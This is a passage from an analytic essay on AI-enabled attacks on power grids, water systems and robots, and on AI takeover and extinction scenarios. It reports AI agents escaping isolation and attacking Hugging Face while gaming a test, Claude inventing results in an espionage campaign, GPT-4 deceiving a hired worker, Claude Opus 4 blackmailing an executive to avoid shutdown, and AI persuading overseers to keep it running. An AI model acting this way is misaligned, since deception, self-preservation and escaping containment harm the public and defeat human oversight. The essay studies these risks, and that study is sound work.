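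Manual operation shortened both Ukrainian blackouts, but it requires people who can get to the equipment and know how to run it by hand. E-ISAC observed that the three companies attacked in 2015 were attractive targets because they had automated their networks enough that someone could open switches at many substations remotely. If a company automates further and also lets its field crews go, an attacker can reach more of its equipment and the company can no longer fall back on manual operation.

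Human control can also be too slow. Before the blackout in Spain and Portugal, Spain's grid operator had devices that could lower dangerously high voltage, but staff had to connect them manually. About 58% of the devices' capacity was in use when the crisis began, and staff had no time to connect the rest, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators.

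Recovery is also faster when replacements are at hand. Iran had centrifuges to replace the broken ones. The smaller Polish heating plant had copies of its controllers' programs, so its staff could reset the machines and reload the programs.

### What would make an outage last

Large power transformers are the hardest part of a grid to replace. They change the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances, and the biggest weigh hundreds of tons. Manufacturers build most of them to order. In 2024 the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council reported waiting times of 80 to 210 weeks, or roughly one and a half to four years.

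Grid companies keep some spares and can reroute power around a missing transformer, so losing one would not necessarily cause a long blackout. Losing dozens in the same region could leave it with too little power for a year or more, which would make the third level of severity, a months-long collapse of basic services, possible. But no known cyberattack has destroyed a large transformer. To destroy dozens, an attacker would have to create harmful electrical conditions at many sites and defeat the protection that normally disconnects each transformer, before the companies understood what was happening.

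An outage also grows when one failure causes the next, as in the blackout in Spain and Portugal. Power stations disconnect automatically to protect themselves when the voltage gets too high. Some of the Spanish stations had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each time one of them disconnected, the voltage rose further for the others. ENTSO-E identified three large disconnections within 20 seconds, which together removed about 2 gigawatts of generation. Four seconds later, the power lines connecting Spain with France and Morocco had disconnected too.

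The expert panel blamed a combination of factors, including power stations whose protective settings did not meet the rules and a narrow gap between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators disconnect. This is mildly reassuring about deliberate attacks, because an outsider would need to know when a grid was already this fragile. An attacker who did know could cause a very large blackout by disconnecting relatively little. The automatic disconnections spread the blackout, but they also help recovery because they leave most of the machinery undamaged. That is partly why 50 million people could have power again within a day.

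In Texas, the failures reinforced each other more slowly. Gas-fired power stations depend on equipment that produces and moves gas, and some of that equipment needs electricity. When the grid operator cut off customers, some gas facilities also lost power, leaving the power stations with even less fuel. Freezing equipment contributed more to the shortage, but this feedback made it harder to end.

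Losing communications can create a similar loop. In the Lloyd's scenario, mobile networks shut down after several hours as batteries run flat and generators run out of fuel, so repair crews can no longer tell which areas need them most. Data centres' backup generators also need more fuel in a long blackout.

Unlike an accident, an attacker can prolong an outage by interfering again during repairs. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers remained active in the network for more than two and a half hours after staff began repairs, and they changed settings on some devices, which slowed the work. CERT Polska needed months of analysis to reconstruct what had happened. A company in that position has the same problem as Jaguar Land Rover, because the intruders may still be in its network if it restarts quickly.

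### Robots that receive the same software

Many robots of the same model run the same software, so they lack the variety that protects a power grid. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a single software update could turn millions of robots into an adversary's tools. They count self-driving cars, drones, and machines for homes and businesses as robots.

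The RAND researchers' argument depends on what the robots can do. A hijacked vacuum cleaner can do little harm, but a robot that walks and handles objects could be made to do nearly any physical task. They worry most about robots of this kind that also carry enough computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An attacker would not need to direct each robot, because its onboard software could work out how to carry out an instruction.

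In the worst case the researchers describe, a state or a misaligned AGI uses hijacked robots and vehicles to attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container shipping. The researchers present this scenario as an illustration and do not estimate its probability. They also note that experts disagree on when AGI will exist.

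A single faulty update can already crash millions of machines at once, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. But crashing a machine is much easier than making it carry out a coordinated attack, and if a fleet of robots merely stopped working, the result would be a costly disruption. The RAND scenario also depends on capable robots being common in homes, streets and workplaces.

Vermeer and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the risk. Robots could accept updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station, and accept wireless signals only from authorised controllers, with narrow exceptions. Regulators could ban AGI from robots' control systems and require software that can only navigate and do the assigned job.

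Other proposals would limit the harm a hijacked robot could do. The researchers suggest giving robots only the speed and strength their tasks require. For example, a gardening robot needs little speed, and a robot that cares for elderly people needs only a gentle grip. They also suggest leaving out any sensor, arm or processor the task does not require. They would ban armed robots from civilian use and keep robots out of especially sensitive sites. They would also require a safe shutdown mode, in which a malfunctioning robot first avoids people, then avoids critical infrastructure, and finally goes somewhere to wait for repair.

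The limits on the robot's body look more dependable than the limits on its updates, because a weak motor stays weak whatever software the robot runs. A charging station can block software from an unknown sender, but if attackers have broken into the manufacturer, the malicious update will arrive with the manufacturer's approval. CrowdStrike's customers received the faulty update through the normal channel. However, the RAND researchers acknowledge that the abilities that make a robot dangerous are often the ones that make it worth buying, so companies will resist giving them up and some manufacturers may ignore the rules.

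Robots could also slow recovery from an attack. Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots take over much of the repair work on power lines and pipelines, there may be too few trained people left to do it when nobody trusts the robots.

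## How far AI systems can carry out such attacks

Governments have long described cyberattacks as strategic weapons, but known attacks have mostly had local, short-lived effects. The RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives three reasons: attackers struggle to predict what an operation will do, the rules on classified information are complex, and too few people have the skills to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

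Sulmeyer argues that AI agents will make broad and lasting effects more achievable, mainly by easing the shortage of experts. This shortage limits how many targets an attacker can prepare for. If preparing an attack on one substation took five specialists six months, preparing attacks on fifty would take 125 person-years. A blackout lasting months would require damage at many sites at once, so AI agents that could do this work would help attackers most with the most severe attacks.

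### Prediction and secrecy

An attacker has to know a power station's equipment, settings and protective devices to predict what a command will do to it. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told reporters in November 2026 that infrastructure varied greatly between countries and industries from the 1980s until about 2021. Substations in Washington and Tokyo, for example, had different equipment and ways of communicating. Attackers therefore had to design each physically destructive attack separately, according to HeadTopics' *Cyberattacks are surging, and not only against IT*, a Japanese account of the briefing.

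AI can speed up some of this preparation. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks explains in Sabin's *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026) that attackers once had to obtain a device or study its technical manuals before they could target it. But manuals do not include a particular power company's relay settings, and nobody can rehearse an attack on a working grid without risking discovery. These limits will probably ease more slowly than the shortage of experts.

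How accurately an attacker must predict the effects of an attack depends on the attacker's aim. A government that wants to black out one city for a day without starting a war needs a precise prediction. Someone who wants as much damage as possible can tolerate surprises, as NotPetya's spread from Ukraine to the rest of the world showed. An AI acting to keep itself running would have to be careful, since a blackout that spread further than it predicted could reach its own data centres.

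Secrecy rules mainly restrict governments, since criminal gangs and rogue AIs have no classification rules to follow. An intelligence agency with hidden access to a foreign power company has reason to tell few people, because the access may become useless once the other side learns of it. As a result, the officers planning a wider campaign may not know what access they can count on. An AI agent could search classified files quickly, but officials would still have to decide who may see them and who may order an attack. Dotterer, Hauptman and colleagues, in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, list insufficient governance and the risk of escalation among the obstacles to military use of AI agents.

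### The shortage of experts

Two RAND studies from 2026 suggest that AI has very recently begun to ease the shortage of experts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which examined whether AI models helped people who were not expert hackers carry out offensive tasks.

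In a study using 2025 AI models, participants generally struggled even with AI assistance, and almost nobody completed the harder challenges. The researchers found no statistically significant benefit from the assistance, but they could not rule out a small one.

A month after publishing that study, RAND published a very different assessment of newer systems. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with humans and concluded that the AI of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

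Better models and a different way of using them probably each explain part of the difference. A novice who asks a chatbot for advice still has to understand the answer, type the commands and work out what went wrong, whereas an agent does those things itself. Comparing the two studies therefore doesn't show how much the models alone improved, though only the combined effect matters to a would-be attacker.

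### Simulated attacks

AISI tests whether an AI model can carry out a whole attack by placing it in a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company's network. The attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

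Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88% (95% confidence intervals). The apparent improvement between April and May could therefore be luck. The finding that models from two companies could finish the attack at all is much firmer.

Long attacks require high reliability because one failed step can end them. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96% chance of success at each step to finish three attempts in ten. At 98% per step, it would finish about half. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry them, but small gains in reliability can still make a large difference to a long attack.

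AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, is more relevant to physical damage. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

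AISI also measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the two newest models then exceeded that trend too. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, though each would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI cannot tell at what length the model would begin to fail, because its longest task takes 12 hours.

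These tests are easier than real attacks in several ways. The ranges represent small, weakly protected networks, and the model starts with access to them. Nobody watches for intruders, and alarms have no consequences. The simulation also has no staff who can take manual control, as staff in Ukraine did to restore power. But AISI limited each range attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and it expects that models would do better with more. It tested these models in spring 2026, and the best models since then are probably more capable.

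*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments that add an active defender, also an AI agent. In the better of two sessions on a simulated company network, the attacking agents took just over four hours to gain full control of 11 of the 13 computers they discovered. But under some other conditions, the AI defenders stopped the attackers from reaching any of their goals. Tests on undefended networks are therefore a poor guide to how well an attacker would do against an active defender.

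Frenos, an industrial security company, tested how well AI models could plan attacks on systems such as the software that monitors water treatment. It gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to plan the steps to a particular objective. Three models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, according to Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models did so in only 18% to 32% of attempts.

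Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the low scores reflect weaker skills or refusals to help. The best model with published weights succeeded 36% of the time, and nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published.

Planning an attack falls far short of carrying one out. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos stressed that it had not shown that AI could choose targets or execute attacks without human direction. Frenos also sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a commercial interest in alarming results.

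### Intrusions outside the laboratory

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude models to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions.

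Anthropic reported that during the campaign Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. People had to check its claims, which limits how far an attacker can reduce staff. This account comes from Anthropic, which had the records but also a commercial interest in how people saw its product.

*From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, concludes that attackers who set up an ordinary AI model properly and give it standard tools can hand it much of the work of a team of skilled hackers. This supports Sulmeyer's expectation about scarce experts. In the campaign, though, the attackers stole information, and nobody reported physical damage.

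No human attacker chose the target in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked the company during a cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities of AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack.

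METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. This narrow aim was enough to produce a large, coordinated intrusion into an outside company. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* appears to describe the same incident, which it calls an end-to-end intrusion that lasted several days and crossed several security boundaries.

The agents that India's computer emergency team described also entered places their operators had not intended, and read confidential business records without authorisation. None of these intrusions is known to have caused physical harm, but they are relevant to it because an attacker often has to get through an organisation's ordinary network before reaching its machinery.

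### Attacks on utilities and food supplies

In an AI-assisted attack in Mexico, attackers entered a water utility's office network but failed to reach the water controls, according to Yeni Şafak. They entered the network in January 2026, during a series of break-ins at several government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. They used Claude to survey the network, and it identified a possible way into the controls through a connected device whose login page asked only for a password.

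By August, US officials had warned that hackers were using an AI-generated program against a device common in critical infrastructure, and that the device had played a key role in a series of attacks on American water systems. Sabin reports that in some towns the attackers changed the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution.

These attacks are the clearest sign so far that AI has helped someone interfere with a public utility. But the disruption was limited, and the published details do not show that the AI-generated program caused the pressure changes. Experts told Sabin that AI was reducing the time and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses rather than fundamentally changing how hackers get in.

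Around the same time, Iran-backed hackers reportedly forced a British power plant to shut down for four days. The shutdown did not affect Britain's wider electricity supply. Mueller had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. The type of plant and the devices involved remained unknown, and nobody had publicly tied AI to the British attack.

In October 2026, attackers raised the temperature of refrigerators in hundreds of supermarkets in France, which ruined food and started fires, according to CBS News' *Hackers turn up the heat in refrigerators at hundreds of supermarkets*. The economy minister said the attack affected about 700 food distribution sites. Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* reports that temperatures reached 50°C.

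Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the French security company Synacktiv, said a 15-year-old could have carried out the attack. No report has linked it to AI. The attack shows that Sulmeyer's two most practical limits, unpredictable effects and scarce experts, do not protect equipment that is badly secured and much the same everywhere. Food spoils in any shop's refrigerator if it gets too warm, so the attackers did not need to study each site.

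Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* finds a similar pattern in the official record of American utilities, where every confirmed intrusion used an obvious weakness, such as a factory password or a remote login left on. One campaign compromised at least 75 controllers of the same make, at least 34 of them at water and wastewater systems. But no cyberattack had blacked out the American grid or delivered contaminated water to a household.

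All these attacks belong at the lowest level of severity, costly disruption. They also show that a shortage of experts was only one of the things keeping damage low. Attackers could already reach many poorly protected machines, but most of these could do little harm or had staff nearby who could switch to manual control. AI makes it easier to reach more machines, but it does not increase the harm that a machine such as a water pump can do.

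### Incremental change or a new kind of threat

In July 2025, the Federation of American Scientists gathered about fifty experts from government, industry and universities to discuss AI and cyberattacks. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) records broad agreement that AI had incrementally improved attackers' existing methods but had not given them fundamentally new ones.

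The experts' main explanation was that criminals already made plenty of money from deceptive emails, stolen passwords and known software flaws, so they had little reason to build new tools. The experts also doubted that agents were reliable enough for long operations. The best agents then succeeded only half the time on software tasks of about an hour. But the experts warned that reliability was improving fast and that even brief autonomy could speed up an attack.

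*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) is much more alarming. It considers what would happen if a government built an AI agent to plan and run cyberattacks by itself, then lost control of it. Its argument doesn't require an AI smarter than people.

Dubber and Lazar first consider why a government would build a military AI agent. A government can coerce another country by threatening its electricity, fuel or water, so it would probably design the agent to attack those targets. A small country might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its leadership, as a cheaper alternative to nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind would push governments to deploy such agents before testing them properly.

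An out-of-control armed robot eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, but a rogue software agent could spread copies of itself, or parts of copies, across computers in many countries. Defenders would have to find all of them, because any they missed could rebuild the rest. Dubber and Lazar think that removing such an agent completely might require re-engineering large parts of the world's telecommunications.

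Three objections get a reply in the paper:

- Autonomous agents are too fragile. Dubber and Lazar answer that computer networks are easier to interpret than the physical world, because data travel in standard, labelled formats. WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage with no ability to adapt at all.
- An AI model is so large that defenders would notice it being copied. Dubber and Lazar point to several thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that companies failed to detect in time.
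- Governments could ban such agents. Dubber and Lazar reply that cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and that a country cannot prove what it has without revealing the flaws its weapons depend on.

The reply about fragility has several weaknesses. WannaCry spread quickly but lasted only a few hours, and damage to office computers does not show that an agent could understand an unfamiliar power station. Each copy of a model also needs suitable chips and electricity to run. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that slow connections would limit a model spread over many distant computers, but they consider this an engineering problem that well-funded governments could solve within a few years.

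Evidence since 2025 has weakened the cautious view. In AISI's tests, models completed attacks that would take a human 20 hours, so there is now much less reason to doubt their reliability. The Federation of American Scientists had reported that AI systems evaded safeguards in experiments but not in real cyber incidents. They have since done so in the Hugging Face incident.

The economic explanation has held up better. The attack on French refrigerators succeeded with simple methods, and an attacker who can get in with a default password has little need for advanced AI. The first attackers to start using advanced AI may be those who lack the staff for everything they want to do, such as governments that want to prepare attacks on many targets at once.

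The same evidence makes part of Dubber and Lazar's argument more plausible. In 2025 they thought the hardest stage to automate was deciding what to do inside a network and doing it. Agents have since done this in simulations and, at Hugging Face, against a real company. But none of the cases here involved an AI that kept itself running across stolen computers while defenders tried to remove it, which is how an intrusion becomes a lasting threat in their argument.

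The paper also falls well short of showing that an AI agent could cause mass death. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that would inflict enormous losses, and puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of the range. But the attack it describes in detail, on a country's election records, would cause a political crisis and few if any deaths. To cause losses on the scale of the tsunami, an agent would have to cause prolonged failures of power or water, and the paper does not show how it would get past protective relays, manual controls and repair crews.

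### Repairing flaws and hardening infrastructure

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers, and they have some advantages. A software company can search its own code for flaws before selling the software, and one repair can protect every customer. AISI says that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. One participant at the 2025 roundtable expected AI to let defenders fix flaws at a speed and scale that attackers could not match.

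After a flaw is found, the repair still has to reach the machine. Danfoss, one of several manufacturers whose refrigeration systems the French attackers targeted, had fixed similar flaws that Synacktiv reported three years earlier. To update some refrigeration systems, a technician has to visit each device with a USB stick. Industrial equipment often runs continuously, and Sabin notes that testing or upgrading it can interrupt services that people need. Rushed repairs are also risky, and may have caused some of the outages of November 2026.

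Organisations also struggle to use AI for defence. The Federation of American Scientists cites the cost of fitting new tools into existing systems, the burden of regulation and the number of security alerts that staff already have to sort through. Attackers have no such obligations and can experiment freely on other people's networks.

Funding is a particular problem for water systems. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, according to Hammer, and many have no IT department. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic security measures, then withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups. In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) call for stronger defences at large utilities, hands-on help for small ones and federal support for both. Lee thinks regulation has worked better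 for electricity, where companies had to improve their security and could recover the cost through customers' bills.

Dubber and Lazar recommend measures that would limit the damage even after an attacker gets in. A water company could separate its networks so that an intruder in one cannot move to another. It could also keep manual controls that work without the network, paper records, and offline instructions for restarting. This advice is not new, and companies have often neglected it because of the cost.

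People disagree about whether hardening would still work against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. RAND's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* hypothesises that it could. The safeguards it considers include encryption, limits on how much data a connection can carry, and air gaps, which separate a computer from outside networks. These measures are attractive because they rest on mathematics and physics. For example, greater intelligence does not by itself create a missing physical connection.

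The weak point of a safeguard is the people and devices around it. Stuxnet crossed the air gap at Natanz, and encryption does not help if somebody with the key is tricked into using it. RAND suggests requiring several people to act together to bypass a control. If an AI had an independent one-in-ten chance of deceiving each of three people, it would deceive all three about once in a thousand attempts. But the chances would not be independent if all three relied on the same falsified screen, as the operators at Natanz did.

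Hardening is also slow. Utilities can take years to replace their equipment, while AISI measures improvement in AI models over months, so the new equipment may be designed for less capable attackers than it will face. And safeguards cover only the attacks their designers thought of, which is a serious limitation against an opponent that might think of others.

As with robots, the most dependable protections are probably physical limits on what a machine can do. A chemical pump too small to deliver a toxic dose stays safe even if an attacker takes over its controller. Some equipment can't be limited this way because its normal work requires dangerous amounts of power or chemicals, so a utility still has to keep attackers out or have people ready to intervene.

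## Reaching people through computers, and the step to extinction

An AI with no body could get almost any physical job done if it found a person to do it. People can drive lorries, open locked doors or work in laboratories, while a hijacked pump can only pump. The AI could pay, persuade, deceive or threaten people using only messages and perhaps some money.

AI models have done parts of this in tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, researchers tested whether it could get help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The job was to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher was operating the website for the model, so the test is better evidence that the model could deceive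 someone than that it could act on its own.

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave AI models access to the email of a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. The experiment does not show how often such a threat would work, because the executive was fictional.

Criminals have used AI to deceive people with much more at stake. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues.

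Working through people also has limits that working through software does not. Helpers need the right skills and access, and they may do the job badly or change their minds. People who have been threatened also have a strong reason to go to the police.

An AI could make up for refusals by asking more people, but then more people could report it. Suppose it asked a million people to help with a serious crime, and one in 100,000 agreed while one in 1,000 told the police. It would have 10 accomplices and 1,000 police reports. These rates are invented, but openly asking for such help would probably produce more reports than recruits. Hiding the purpose would avoid much of this problem, but only for jobs that look ordinary, because the people doing them would see nothing to report.

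### How persuasive AI models are

The most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from AISI and the University of Oxford. It describes four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a person. To isolate the effect of persuasion, the researchers compared the results with those of a control group, who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

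The researchers made the human side as strong as they could. They ran a tournament with 1,154 members of the public and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and typically had experience of about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

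| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points on average. Among people who at first opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

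The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Opinions moved further in conversations with more factual claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

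The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the control group.

Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations.

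Recruiting an accomplice is much harder than any of these. The participants had signed up for a paid study and were willing to read a stranger's messages for a quarter of an hour. Giving 20 pence of unexpected money to a well-known charity is legal and costs almost nothing, whereas helping with an attack could lead to prison. An accomplice might also have to stay willing for weeks. And it's doubtful that a lack of information is what keeps people from committing crimes.

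But an AI looking for accomplices would need only a few, and an average is a poor guide to how the most easily influenced people would respond. The AI could also talk to the same person every day. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

The results are more relevant to people whose jobs already involve deciding what an AI may do. An engineer deciding whether to give an AI system more access, or to keep it running after a strange incident, weighs arguments and evidence much as the participants did. If the AI persuaded the engineer, it would gain that access or stay running without anyone having to break the law.

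### RAND's three extinction scenarios

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the ability to persuade or deceive people as one of four capabilities an AI would need to cause human extinction. Vermeer and two co-authors started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

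Vermeer's team asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. They didn't estimate a probability. Forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%, but Vermeer explains in Scientific American that his team doubted such numbers were much use to policymakers. Instead, they took three dangers commonly seen as threats to the species and worked out what extinction by each would require.

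The first was nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways the researchers thought AI could cause one. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, using false messages about an enemy or falsified technical data. Or it might gain control of the weapons without authorisation.

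The researchers found no plausible way for any of this to cause human extinction. The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, but people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

Even so, a nuclear war on that scale would kill vastly more than 1,000 people and would probably destroy basic services in many countries for months or years. It might also begin because a few officials believed something false, so an AI that reached people through computers could do enormous harm without a single willing accomplice.

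The researchers could not determine whether engineered pathogens were a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. They thought pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they reached, but some communities would isolate themselves and survive. An AI would need human helpers or generally capable robots for the physical work, and would then have to reach the isolated survivors after most of the people who maintained it had died. The researchers expected that the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly have shut down by then.

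The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. The researchers thought ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. The researchers called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they were unsure what AI would contribute.

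This quantity would be hard to produce in secret. It is less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, so an operation one-hundredth the size of the plastics industry might need most of a century to make it. Throughout that time, the AI would have to keep workers, inspectors and atmospheric scientists from finding out.

An attacker could also combine methods. For example, a pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where people survived. The researchers add that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

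From the three scenarios they drew four requirements. To exterminate humanity, an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer writes that an attempt to cause extinction would fail without all four capabilities, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. If he is right, a malfunction cannot cause extinction, although it could cause a lesser disaster. He also thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but remains possible.

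He opposes halting AI development on these grounds, because people value its likely benefits. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. These measures also work against human attackers.

RAND's approach is useful because it replaces a vague fear with specific requirements that other people can dispute. But three scenarios cannot cover everything an AI might try, and there is no historical precedent to check the answers against. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* points out that extinction from any cause would take events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened, which leaves any estimate deeply uncertain.

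### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, replied to RAND a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The Observatory objects that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND's researchers thought of. Its more important objection is that RAND studied the wrong sequence of events.

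RAND's scenarios involve an AI trying to kill everyone while governments and survivors resist. The Observatory argues that an AI could take control of society first, which would require far fewer deaths. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which it says killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million. The Netherlands then surrendered. On this argument, an AI in control could bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time. A defender of the argument adds in the comments on the post that the AI would be in no hurry, since it would have billions of years.

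If an AI gained that much power, several of the obstacles RAND identifies would be easier to overcome. An AI that ruled the chemical industry would not need to hide a project lasting a century. It could spend decades finding isolated communities while people went on repairing its data centres. The Observatory also disputes RAND's view that capable robots would have to be common before an AI could spread a pathogen. It argues that an AI could hire or convince people to do the work. It suggests that the money could come from hacking banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, but admits that all this is speculative.

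The reply does not refute other parts of RAND's case. It does not dispute the calculation that nuclear weapons alone would leave survivors. It accepts that the AI would have to want extinction, and it puts even more weight than RAND does on persuading and deceiving people. Patience would only delay the AI's need to operate without human maintainers. A ruling AI could rely on human labour for as long as it liked, but it could hardly kill the last people who maintained it and then hunt for survivors unless machines had taken over that maintenance.

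One reader responded that the RAND researchers had deliberately considered only ways of killing everyone, and that bringing in loss of control unfairly changed the question. This is a fair defence of the researchers, who answered the question they set. It is less helpful for judging whether extinction could happen, since conquest could also lead to extinction.

The dispute therefore depends on whether an AI could take control of a society, and the Observatory offers little evidence on this. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy the country. An AI would need people or robots to do what that army did. Bombing does not reliably produce surrender either. The German air raids of 1940 and 1941 killed more than 40,000 British civilians, about seven times the Dutch toll as a share of population, and Britain kept fighting.

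The phrase "loss of control" can also make the step to extinction look smaller than it is. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses it for situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. A group of agents that escaped from a test and attacked a company could qualify. The Observatory needs something much stronger: an AI with the power of a government over a whole population. Many failures of oversight could occur without any of them giving an AI that power.

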